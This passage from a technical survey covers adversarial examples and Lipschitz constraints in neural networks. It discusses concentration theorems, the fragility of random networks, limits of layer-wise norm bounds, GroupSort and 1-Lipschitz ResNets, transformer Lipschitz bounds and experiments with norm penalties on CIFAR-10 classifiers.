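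One of the architectures has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, which makes its errors easy to analyse. The network is perfect if 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. It reached a perfect solution with 50 million training points, but with one million, most of the coefficients fell outside this range, even though the network made no errors on 20 million test points. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, minimising cross-entropy moved the network away from it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack succeeded again.

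The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors on the sphere, and a classifier can avoid errors on these data entirely. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data.

### Limits for generated images and for the pixel cube

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with images from a generator, a function that turns a vector of d independent standard normal numbers into a picture. Suppose that the generator has Lipschitz constant G and that no class contains more than half of the pictures. For any classifier, the share of pictures with a robust radius of at most η is then at least

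1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2G²)).

With η = 2G, this is 83%. If we scale the pictures to have the same average norm as the random vectors, that norm is about √d. For G = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is then 20% of the norm when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The generator's smoothness causes the problem here, however smooth or rough the classifier is.

More classes make the limit stricter. The general form of the theorem limits the median robust radius to at most 0.67G for two equally common classes, 0.36G for ten and 0.20G for a thousand. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers rarely disagree, they share adversarial perturbations for most pictures.

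They then compared the limit with trained networks, using generators with d = 100. The table gives the perturbation length that is enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images, as a share of the average image norm.

| Data and network | Theoretical limit | Attack within the generated pictures | Any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
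| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails at 1/500 of the distance that the theorem allows. Fawzi and colleagues think the theorem's limit is loose, which may explain part of this gap. But they show how to modify any classifier, without changing its decisions on the generated pictures, so that its radius against all perturbations is at least half its radius against perturbations that stay within those pictures. The nearly thirtyfold gap between the two attacks on this network is therefore avoidable in principle.

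Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixels between 0 and 1, so that the pictures lie in a cube. They assume that each class has a probability density with a finite maximum U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial perturbation of length at most ε, with probability at least

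1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. By comparison, a typical picture with 3,072 random pixel values has a norm of 32.

The result depends heavily on U. At ε = 10, the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁴. A class spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.81 already has a density above this, because the modest restriction on each pixel compounds over 3,072 pixels.

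### Real images are not evenly spread

Real images are far more restricted than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the consequence by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of coordinates by b². They prove that the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the norm of the images, so adding dimensions in this way does not make the task more fragile.

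Ordinary training nevertheless gave less robust networks on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in training. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the network grew with b, as the theorem predicts. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 coordinates. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They argue that this is because the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

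Gilmer and colleagues made a similar check on MNIST by constructing a set that contains about 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so a similar number of errors could lie about five times as far away. Such a set can exist because MNIST digits vary strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

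*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that these arguments fail if natural images lie deep inside the region of their class. Random points of a high-dimensional region tend to be near its surface, but images are not random points. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) gives a way to estimate concentration from samples of real data and concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

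Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem covers every classifier, including people. If small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. None of these theorems proves that robust image classifiers are impossible.

### Random weights make a network fragile on any data

Other work assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. It considers a fixed input to a network whose weights are drawn at random, as is usual before training. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, stress that the fragility in this setting comes from the network, so it can occur even when a stable classifier exists for the same data.

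The simplest example is a linear score w · x, where x has norm √d and the entries of w are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The norm of w is then close to 1, and the score is a standard normal variable. The distance from x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖, which is below 2 about 95% of the time. With d = 3,072, a distance of 2 is less than 4% of the input's norm. This is the earlier calculation for x₁, except that the weights now have the random direction instead of the input.

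Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to a network with one hidden layer of k units,

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ · ψ(wᵢ · x),

where ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is random with a length of about 1. For a wide ReLU network, the score at an input of norm √d is roughly normal with variance ½, and the gradient has a length of about √½. If the score were exactly linear, the distance to the boundary would again be the absolute value of a standard normal number.

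The argument also requires the score to be nearly linear over such distances. For smooth activation functions, the second derivatives are at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over a step of constant length, and a single step along it reverses the sign of the score. ReLU needs a separate argument because its slope jumps at zero, but the conclusion is the same. Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU networks, the same direction, Σ aᵢwᵢ, works for different inputs.

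The weights in these results are of ordinary size. Daniely and Schacham studied deeper ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. With the usual scaling, the spectral norm of each layer is very probably below 2, so capping each layer's spectral norm at 2 would not change the network. Shrinking the weights would only rescale the score.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove the result for any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also show that it fails for extremely deep networks, because a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with d. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it gives practically every input the same decision.

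Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width. Their proof only needs the score to be nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction. They also point out that this work explains why a simple gradient step finds adversarial examples, whereas the concentration theorems show only that such examples are common.

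The results now also cover convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random first-layer weights. Concentration over all rotations then implies that a nearby adversarial example exists, but does not give a way to find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step finds such an example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the shortest possible distance, because even a random linear score requires a step of that order. The proof requires a fixed depth and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

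A random network is untrained, so a change in its decision is not an error in the usual sense. The evidence on trained networks is limited. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, after scaling every image to a norm of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

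### The Lipschitz constant of a random network

The studies of random networks measure the gradient near one input. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined the global constant. For very wide ReLU networks with H hidden layers and no biases, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, up to a fixed factor,

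√d · √(ln(eH)).

The factor √d comes from the scaling of the weights. At an input of norm √d, the scores are also of order √d, so the ratio of margin to constant is again of order one. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) notes that the more usual scaling divides such constants by √d.

Depth has little effect, since the factor √(ln(eH)) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. The gradient at a typical input is also of order √d, so the small certificate reflects real fragility here. In the network with one unit per data point, by contrast, the global constant came from a few steep regions far from the data.

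### Small in Euclidean distance, large per pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If each of d pixels may change by up to ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length can reach ε√d. A score with Euclidean Lipschitz constant L can therefore change by up to Lε√d. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the perturbation is hard to see, but it can change a 1-Lipschitz score by up to 1.74.

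The share of the factor √d that an attacker can use depends on how the score spreads its weight across the inputs. For example, suppose two classifiers label pictures whose 3,072 pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One uses only the first pixel, with the score x₁ − ½. The other uses average brightness, with the score (Σxᵢ − d/2)/√d.

| | First pixel | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|
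| Euclidean Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Per-pixel Lipschitz constant | 1 | 55.4 |
| Average robust radius, Euclidean | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average robust radius, per pixel | 64/255 | 1/255 |
| Decisions that change at 8/255 per pixel | 6% | practically all |

Random networks resemble the brightness classifier in that their weight is spread over all the pixels, so many tiny changes can add up. Dirksen and colleagues find that the per-pixel Lipschitz constant of these networks is of order d · √(ln(eH)), which is √d times the Euclidean one.

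The first-pixel classifier also shows why the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is weak for per-pixel attacks on the cube. Half of the cube lies on each side of the classifier's boundary, but a change of 8/255 per pixel reaches the boundary from only 6% of the points. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that robustness in one norm can come at the expense of robustness in another. It also stresses that when images vary in only a few dimensions, many directions lead away from the data, and a boundary that separates the images well may still be close to them in those directions.

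A Euclidean certificate also covers per-pixel attacks, but its radius must be divided by √d. The radius of 36/255 that Béthune and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 therefore covers changes of up to 0.65/255 per pixel, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

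## What layer-by-layer limits do to the functions a network can represent

Béthune and colleagues proved that any decision rule with a gap between its classes has a 1-Lipschitz score whose certificates equal the robust radii. But norm constraints limit the layer-wise bound on a score's Lipschitz constant rather than the constant itself, and a ReLU network may need a bound far above 1 to represent a score whose true constant is 1. If the constraint holds the bound at 1, the network can represent only a scaled-down copy of that score. The copy can make the same decisions, but its margins are smaller, and so are the certificates computed from the layer-wise bound.

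### The absolute value function

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, demonstrated the problem with f(x) = |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The layer-wise bound uses each layer's maximum norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. This norm suits attacks that can change each input coordinate by only a limited amount. The first layer has two rows, (1) and (−1), so its norm is 1. The output layer has the single row (1, 1), so its norm is 2. The product of these norms gives a bound of 2, twice the network's true Lipschitz constant.

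No other ReLU network that computes this function has a smaller bound. To prove this, Huster and colleagues define the "intrinsic variability" I of a function's slope along a line as the sum of all changes in the slope, plus the absolute slope at the far left and far right. For f(x) = x, I = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so I = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The proof follows I through the network:

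- Along a line on which no coordinate changes faster than the position on the line, each input coordinate has I ≤ 2.
- ReLU never increases I. For example, max(0, x) has I = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, the same as x.
- In a weighted sum, the values of I add up at most in proportion to the absolute weights, so a layer multiplies the largest I by at most its maximum norm.

A network with a layer-wise bound of k therefore has I ≤ 2k. Since |x| has I = 4, a network can represent it only if k is at least 2.

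Each additional corner raises the layer-wise bound a network needs. A zigzag with m corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but I = 2m + 2, so it needs a layer-wise bound of at least m + 1. Huster and colleagues point out that no finite bound lets a network closely approximate the sine function, which is also 1-Lipschitz, along the whole line.

They also extend the limit to spectral norms, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum norm. That inequality is false, since a matrix with the single column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of 1.41 and a maximum norm of 1. With one hidden layer, |x| still needs a bound of at least 2 in spectral norms, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but with two hidden layers a bound of 1.73 is enough on a bounded range of inputs. A bound of 1 is not enough at any depth. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*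 (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if every spectral norm is at most 1 and the activation is ReLU or another non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz function of each unit, a score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear.

### The same decisions with smaller margins

Layer-by-layer limits can have a large effect on certificates. Suppose 40 points lie on a line, one unit apart, with alternating classes. The best possible robust radius is then 0.5. A zigzag score that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 at the points has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies this radius at every point. The score has 38 corners, so a ReLU network needs a layer-wise bound of at least 39 in the maximum norm to represent it.

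If a constraint holds the layer-wise bound at 1, no ReLU network can have a margin above 1/78, or about 0.013, at all 40 points. With a margin of m at every point, the slope would have to alternate between at least 2m and at most −2m across the 39 intervals, so I ≥ 156m, but the constraint requires I ≤ 2. Dividing the zigzag by 39 preserves its decisions and its robust radius of 0.5, but reduces the guaranteed radius to 0.013. A limit on the true Lipschitz constant would have left the guaranteed radius at 0.5.

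Training with cross-entropy may not preserve the decisions, because a constrained network may reach a lower loss by leaving out some corners and misclassifying a few points.

Huster and colleagues looked for this limit in practice. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layer norms. A moderate penalty let them certify the network against larger perturbations. As they strengthened the penalty further, ordinary accuracy fell and the certifiable perturbations eventually stopped growing, on the training images as well as the test images. Adding layers helped only slightly with spectral norms, and the deeper networks were difficult to train with maximum norms.

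Much larger certified radii are possible on MNIST. For 95% of the images, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance, so a suitable score could certify these images up to a radius of about 2.03. Huster and colleagues concede that the score in their existence proof would probably generalise poorly. But they attribute the weak certificates to underfitting, because the certificates were weak on the training images too.

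Results with another bound support this explanation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proposed bounding the two layers of such a network together by considering every combination of active and inactive hidden units. In the network for |x|, the slope is 1 if only the first unit is active, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are, so the joint bound is exactly 1. Huster and colleagues found that training with this bound gave better certificates on MNIST. Along one line through input space, the learned score had an intrinsic variability above 2k, where k is the network's joint bound, so no network with a layer-wise bound of k could have computed it. The joint bound is also too large for some functions, because it includes combinations of units that no input can activate together.

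### Large norms whose effects cancel

The layer-wise bound can also be large for a network that outputs zero for every input. Liang and Huang construct such a network from diagonal weight matrices. For example, the first layer can multiply x₁ by 1,000 and x₂ by zero, and the next can multiply the first hidden value by zero and the second by 1,000. Each layer has a norm of 1,000, so the layer-wise bound is a million, but the Lipschitz constant is zero. Both norms can be made arbitrarily large without changing the output.

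The second layer deletes everything that the first has amplified. A norm penalty would shrink both layers without making the output any more stable.

Liang and Huang also object to limits on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, a 1-Lipschitz function cannot fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in absolute value. This is a serious restriction if the network has to predict the value of 1/x. A classifier can avoid it by rescaling its score, but rescaling does not remove the extra restriction that a layer-by-layer limit places on functions with corners.

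### Activations that preserve the gradient

Anil and colleagues attribute the loss of expressive power to how the gradient passes backwards through the network. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so a score can have a slope of 1 only if every layer preserves the gradient's length. ReLU removes the gradient components that belong to inactive units, so it preserves the length only if all the units that affect the output are active, and a ReLU network whose units are always active is linear.

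This conflict appears in trained networks. A ReLU network for MNIST whose layers allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 reached only about 8 on the training data, while a network with a different activation came much closer to 10. At lower limits, more of the ReLU units stayed active most of the time. In the most extreme case, about 10% of them were active for every input and so contributed no nonlinearity.

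The other activation, GroupSort, divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and outputs the larger and the smaller value. If the first layer supplies x and −x, the larger value is |x|, and an output layer with weights 1 and 0 selects it. Both layers have a maximum norm of 1, so the layer-wise bound now equals the true constant.

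Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For Euclidean distances, each row of the first weight matrix must have length at most 1, and every later matrix must have an ∞-norm of at most 1. The proof places two networks side by side and sorts their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions. It then uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two members and can match any two values that the Lipschitz condition allows at two points.

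This argument fails if the constraint applies to spectral norms, because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm 1.41. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although in experiments they found no function that such networks failed to approximate. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) proves that several alternatives, including the absolute value and a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, let 1-Lipschitz networks represent the same functions on bounded sets as GroupSort does.

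Anil and colleagues also measured how large a difference between scores networks with each activation can produce under a fixed Lipschitz bound. They chose pairs of distributions whose average scores can differ by at most 1 under any 1-Lipschitz function, then trained networks whose weight matrices had spectral norms of at most 1 to maximise that difference.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
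|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting all units of a layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks achieved only about half of the possible difference, and the extra depth helped less with 512 inputs than with 128. The best function in this task is a cone with a slope of 1 everywhere, which is especially hard for ReLU networks. A classifier's score need not be that steep everywhere. Even so, in a separate experiment on MNIST, MaxMin networks had higher accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks under the same constraint.

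### Residual layers

ReLU can also represent |x| without waste if the network combines its layers differently. A residual layer adds a correction F(x) to its own input x. In general, its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1 plus that of F, so a stack of such layers has a bound that grows exponentially with depth. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study a special form,

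x ↦ x − τWᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

which is always 1-Lipschitz. With a single input and a weight w, the slope is 1 where the unit is inactive and 1 − τw² where it is active, and the condition on τ keeps both values between −1 and 1. Setting w = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2 gives x + 2 · max(0, −x), which is exactly |x|. One residual layer thus achieves with a bound of 1 what an ordinary ReLU network cannot.

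Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set, and can represent such a function exactly if it has finitely many linear pieces. The proof requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not restrict the norm of the first linear map. In practice, designers restrict that norm to 1, and the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting networks can approximate every such function.

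A second theorem closes this gap. Its networks have linear maps between the residual layers and explicit limits on the norm of every component, and they need a width of only d + 3 for inputs with d coordinates, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. The complete network is 1-Lipschitz, although some of the added maps are not. For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only that their first type of network can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and they do not guarantee that the approximating network is itself 1-Lipschitz.

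Neither theorem limits the network's depth or shows that training finds the right weights. Work on network size continues, and *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) gives approximation rates for MaxMin networks with explicit limits on the weight matrices.

### Tighter estimates of the constant

One can try to calculate the Lipschitz constant more accurately instead of changing the architecture. In each region where the same units stay active, a ReLU network is linear, and its gradient is a product of the weight matrices with the inactive units removed. Pintore and Després (2024) note in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that checking every combination of active and inactive units takes time exponential in the number of units. For 500 hidden units there are about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Even the largest gradient norm over all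 of them may exceed the true constant, since some combinations never occur. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Cheaper bounds take some cancellation between layers into account. For one hidden layer, a bound by Combettes and Pesquet is the average of two numbers:

½ · (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖).

In the network for |x|, the product W₂W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is ½ · (0 + 2) = 1, which is the exact constant. In the small network from the first section, which has a layer-wise bound of 20 and a true constant of 13, the new bound is ½ · (13 + 20) = 16.5. This raises the certified radius at (1, 1) from 0.13 to 0.16, while the true robust radius is 0.2. With K − 1 hidden layers, the formula has 2^(K−1) terms, so it also takes a lot of computation in deep networks. Pintore and Després derive a bound that is at least as tight as this one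 in the maximum norm, and it gave the exact constant in one of their tests.

In large networks, the layer-wise bound can be meaningless. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares it with the largest gradient at any data point checked, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The layer-wise bound was already about 10²⁷ before training.

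They also trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The largest gradient was 136 at the training points and 144 across a million sampled points, while the layer-wise bound was 389. The Lipschitz constant near the data may therefore be much closer to the largest sampled gradient, which is a lower bound, than to the layer-wise bound. But a lower bound cannot certify robustness, because the function may be steeper between the sampled points.

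### A lower limit for networks that fit noise

Even if an architecture can represent every 1-Lipschitz function, a network of a given size may need a large constant to fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n inputs in d dimensions with noisy labels between −1 and 1. If a function with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

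√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as data points, the constant is of order √d. It can be of order 1 only with about nd parameters, the number that von Berg and colleagues' theorem also requires.

The law requires the labels to vary randomly even when the input is fixed. If σ² is the average variance of this noise, fitting below the noise level means a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε for some positive ε. The function must also depend on its parameters in a controlled way. Finally, the inputs have to satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration seen on high-dimensional spheres. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states it, every bounded L-Lipschitz function f must satisfy

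P(|f(x) − E[f(x)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. The 2022 paper extends the law to inputs without it.

The proof compares one function with all the functions that p parameters can produce. Because of isoperimetry, a single L-Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can hardly follow random noise. The probability that its variation matches the noise on n points well enough is at most

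2 exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)).

If we count functions that differ only slightly as one, a family with p parameters contains roughly exponentially many functions in p. For one with Lipschitz constant L to fit the noise in n data points of dimension d by chance, p must be at least of order nd/L². Solving for L gives the law that L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, √(nd/p) is 55 with 50,000 parameters and 12 with a million. These values show only how the limit changes with p. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the law with explicit constants, including a factor of ε/512, which would reduce the limit for a million parameters below 0.03.

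The law implies that a strict Lipschitz limit can prevent a small network from memorising noisy labels, however well its layers are designed. Rescaling does not avoid this limit, because the squared error requires the outputs to match labels of a fixed size. A classifier that needs only the correct sign has no such requirement, so the law does not apply to it directly. The law also concerns the global Lipschitz constant rather than the robust radius, and that constant may come from a region far from the data.

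### Lipschitz limits in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, cannot have a global Lipschitz bound unless their standard attention layers are changed. An attention layer replaces each input vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

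Suppose dot-product self-attention receives three numbers, x, R and −R, and its first output is their average with weights proportional to exp(x²), exp(xR) and exp(−xR). At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is zero. A small increase in x shifts weight from −R to R, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

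In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and residual layers, removed layer normalisation and limited the weight matrices throughout training. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a bounded spectral norm. Each update adds at most the learning rate η to a matrix's norm w, while weight decay of strength λ removes ηλw. The norm therefore cannot grow past 1/λ, so weight decay enforces a hard limit rather than only discouraging large norms. They also used a fast approximation to singular value clipping.

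Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 to 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, their model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the limits on the weights until the bound was 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large would certify robustness only within a negligible radius, even with a score margin of a million.

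Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case that the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, so the weight limits kept the computation within a much smaller range. They calculated the bound by combining the constants of individual components. Tighter methods might lower it, but a bound of 10²⁶⁴ leaves the model's true Lipschitz constant almost entirely unknown.

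## Experiments with norm penalties on trained image classifiers

In theory, a network can be fragile with small norms or stable with large ones, so only experiments can establish whether ordinary training produces fragile or stable networks when a penalty keeps the norms small. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2017 to 2020. Their results depend heavily on the attack used, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

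### Parseval networks and single-step attacks

The simplest gradient attacks compute the gradient at the original image and move the full permitted distance in the direction it indicates, in a single step. This is the best possible attack on a linear score, but it can fail when the gradient changes along the way. Iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and keep the image within the permitted distance.

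Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks with weak single-step attacks. Even against these attacks, according to Liang and Huang, the published figures show only a slight gain in robustness in most cases and a loss in some. The Parseval results are therefore weak evidence that nearly orthogonal layers protect a network against a determined attacker.

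### Four architectures and four penalties

Liang and Huang tested four convolutional architectures more systematically on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and a small RegNet. They trained each one without a penalty, with weight decay, with singular value clipping, and with two versions of a new penalty called norm decay. Norm decay adds the average of the layer norms, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. The two versions use the maximum norm and the column norm, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of a layer's matrix.

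The maximum norm, which suits per-pixel attacks, is also quick to compute. For a typical convolutional layer, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in the filters that feed any one output channel. For a layer with 256 input and 512 output channels, computing this norm a hundred times took 0.009 seconds, compared with 490 seconds for the singular values.

Liang and Huang tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or even 4/255, almost no penalised network classified any pictures correctly. They therefore reduced the limit to 1/255, a single brightness level in an 8-bit image. The table gives accuracy at this limit for some of their settings.

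| Penalty | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 37.0% | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 56.3% | 28.2% | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 | 60.6% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Singular values clipped at 0.5 | 48.8% | 35.2% | 30.5% | 27.7% |
| Singular values clipped at 1.5 | 54.1% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Column-norm decay, 0.01 | 56.5% | 24.5% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
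| Column-norm decay, 0.0001 | 61.1% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 28.1% |
| Maximum-norm decay, 0.01 | 56.9% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 23.2% |
| Maximum-norm decay, 0.0001 | 60.8% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 27.9% |

All 16 networks with a coefficient of 0.01 or a cap of 0.5 were less robust than the same architecture without a penalty, by 7.8 percentage points on average. Many of them still classified unaltered images more accurately. Strong weight decay, for example, cut ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 28.2% but raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.2% to 94.3%. The penalty on the maximum norm, which best matched the attack, caused the largest loss of robust accuracy in the table, from 37.0% to 20.0%.

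The pattern becomes irregular at still stronger settings. Clipping ResNet-18's singular values at 0.1 gave a robust accuracy of 44.1%, the highest for that architecture, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.9%. Column-norm decay with a coefficient of 0.1 gave SENet-18 its highest robust accuracy, 42.3%, but reduced its ordinary accuracy to 78.0%. Weight decay with the same coefficient ruined all four networks. Overall, 25 of the 80 penalised networks were more robust than their unpenalised counterparts.

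Differences of a few points probably mean little, because Liang and Huang give one value per setting and the values vary erratically. Reducing ResNet-18's weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised robust accuracy from 33.9% to 40.9%, although both penalties are very weak. RegNet was less robust with every penalty, even the weakest, than with none, so its unpenalised result may have been unusually high. Architecture affected robustness more than any useful penalty did, since VGG-11 without a penalty was 23 points more robust than ResNet-18.

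Liang and Huang also tested an earlier network that combined orthogonal convolutions with the GroupSort activation. Under attack at 8/255, it classified 8.4% of the pictures correctly, compared with 72.2% without the attack. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5% under the same attack. This is a harsh test for a network designed to resist short Euclidean perturbations, because changing every CIFAR-10 pixel by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. Liang and Huang note that the small gain over zero may come from the activation instead of the norm constraint.

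### Batch normalisation offsets the penalty

While the norms of ResNet-18's convolutional layers fell during training, the norms of its batch-normalisation layers sometimes grew enormously. Liang and Huang describe this growth as compensation. It happens at least partly because normalisation cancels the scale of the incoming weights, so the penalty does not limit the network's overall gain.

To close this gap, they repeated the norm-decay experiments and capped the norm of every batch-normalisation layer at 5 after each training step. With maximum-norm decay at 0.01, ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 20.0% to 27.8%, still below the unpenalised network's 37.0%, while SENet-18's fell from 28.6% to 17.8%. With column-norm decay at 0.01, ResNet-18 no longer learned, classifying only 10.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. The best result was 64.9% for VGG-11 with a weak penalty, compared with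 60.2% without one.

This second experiment is the better test of whether small norms bring robustness, because the network can no longer fully undo the penalty. It still does not test a small Lipschitz constant, since ten normalisation layers, each capped at 5, can together amplify a signal almost ten million times.

### Where weight decay helped

Weight decay shows its clearest benefit in linear classifiers. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor revisited an earlier experiment in which logistic regression distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. When an attacker could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the original classifier was wrong 99% of the time. With weight decay and a starting point based on the average three and the average seven, the error under attack fell to 59%, while the error on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. The attack took a single step, which is optimal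 against a linear score.

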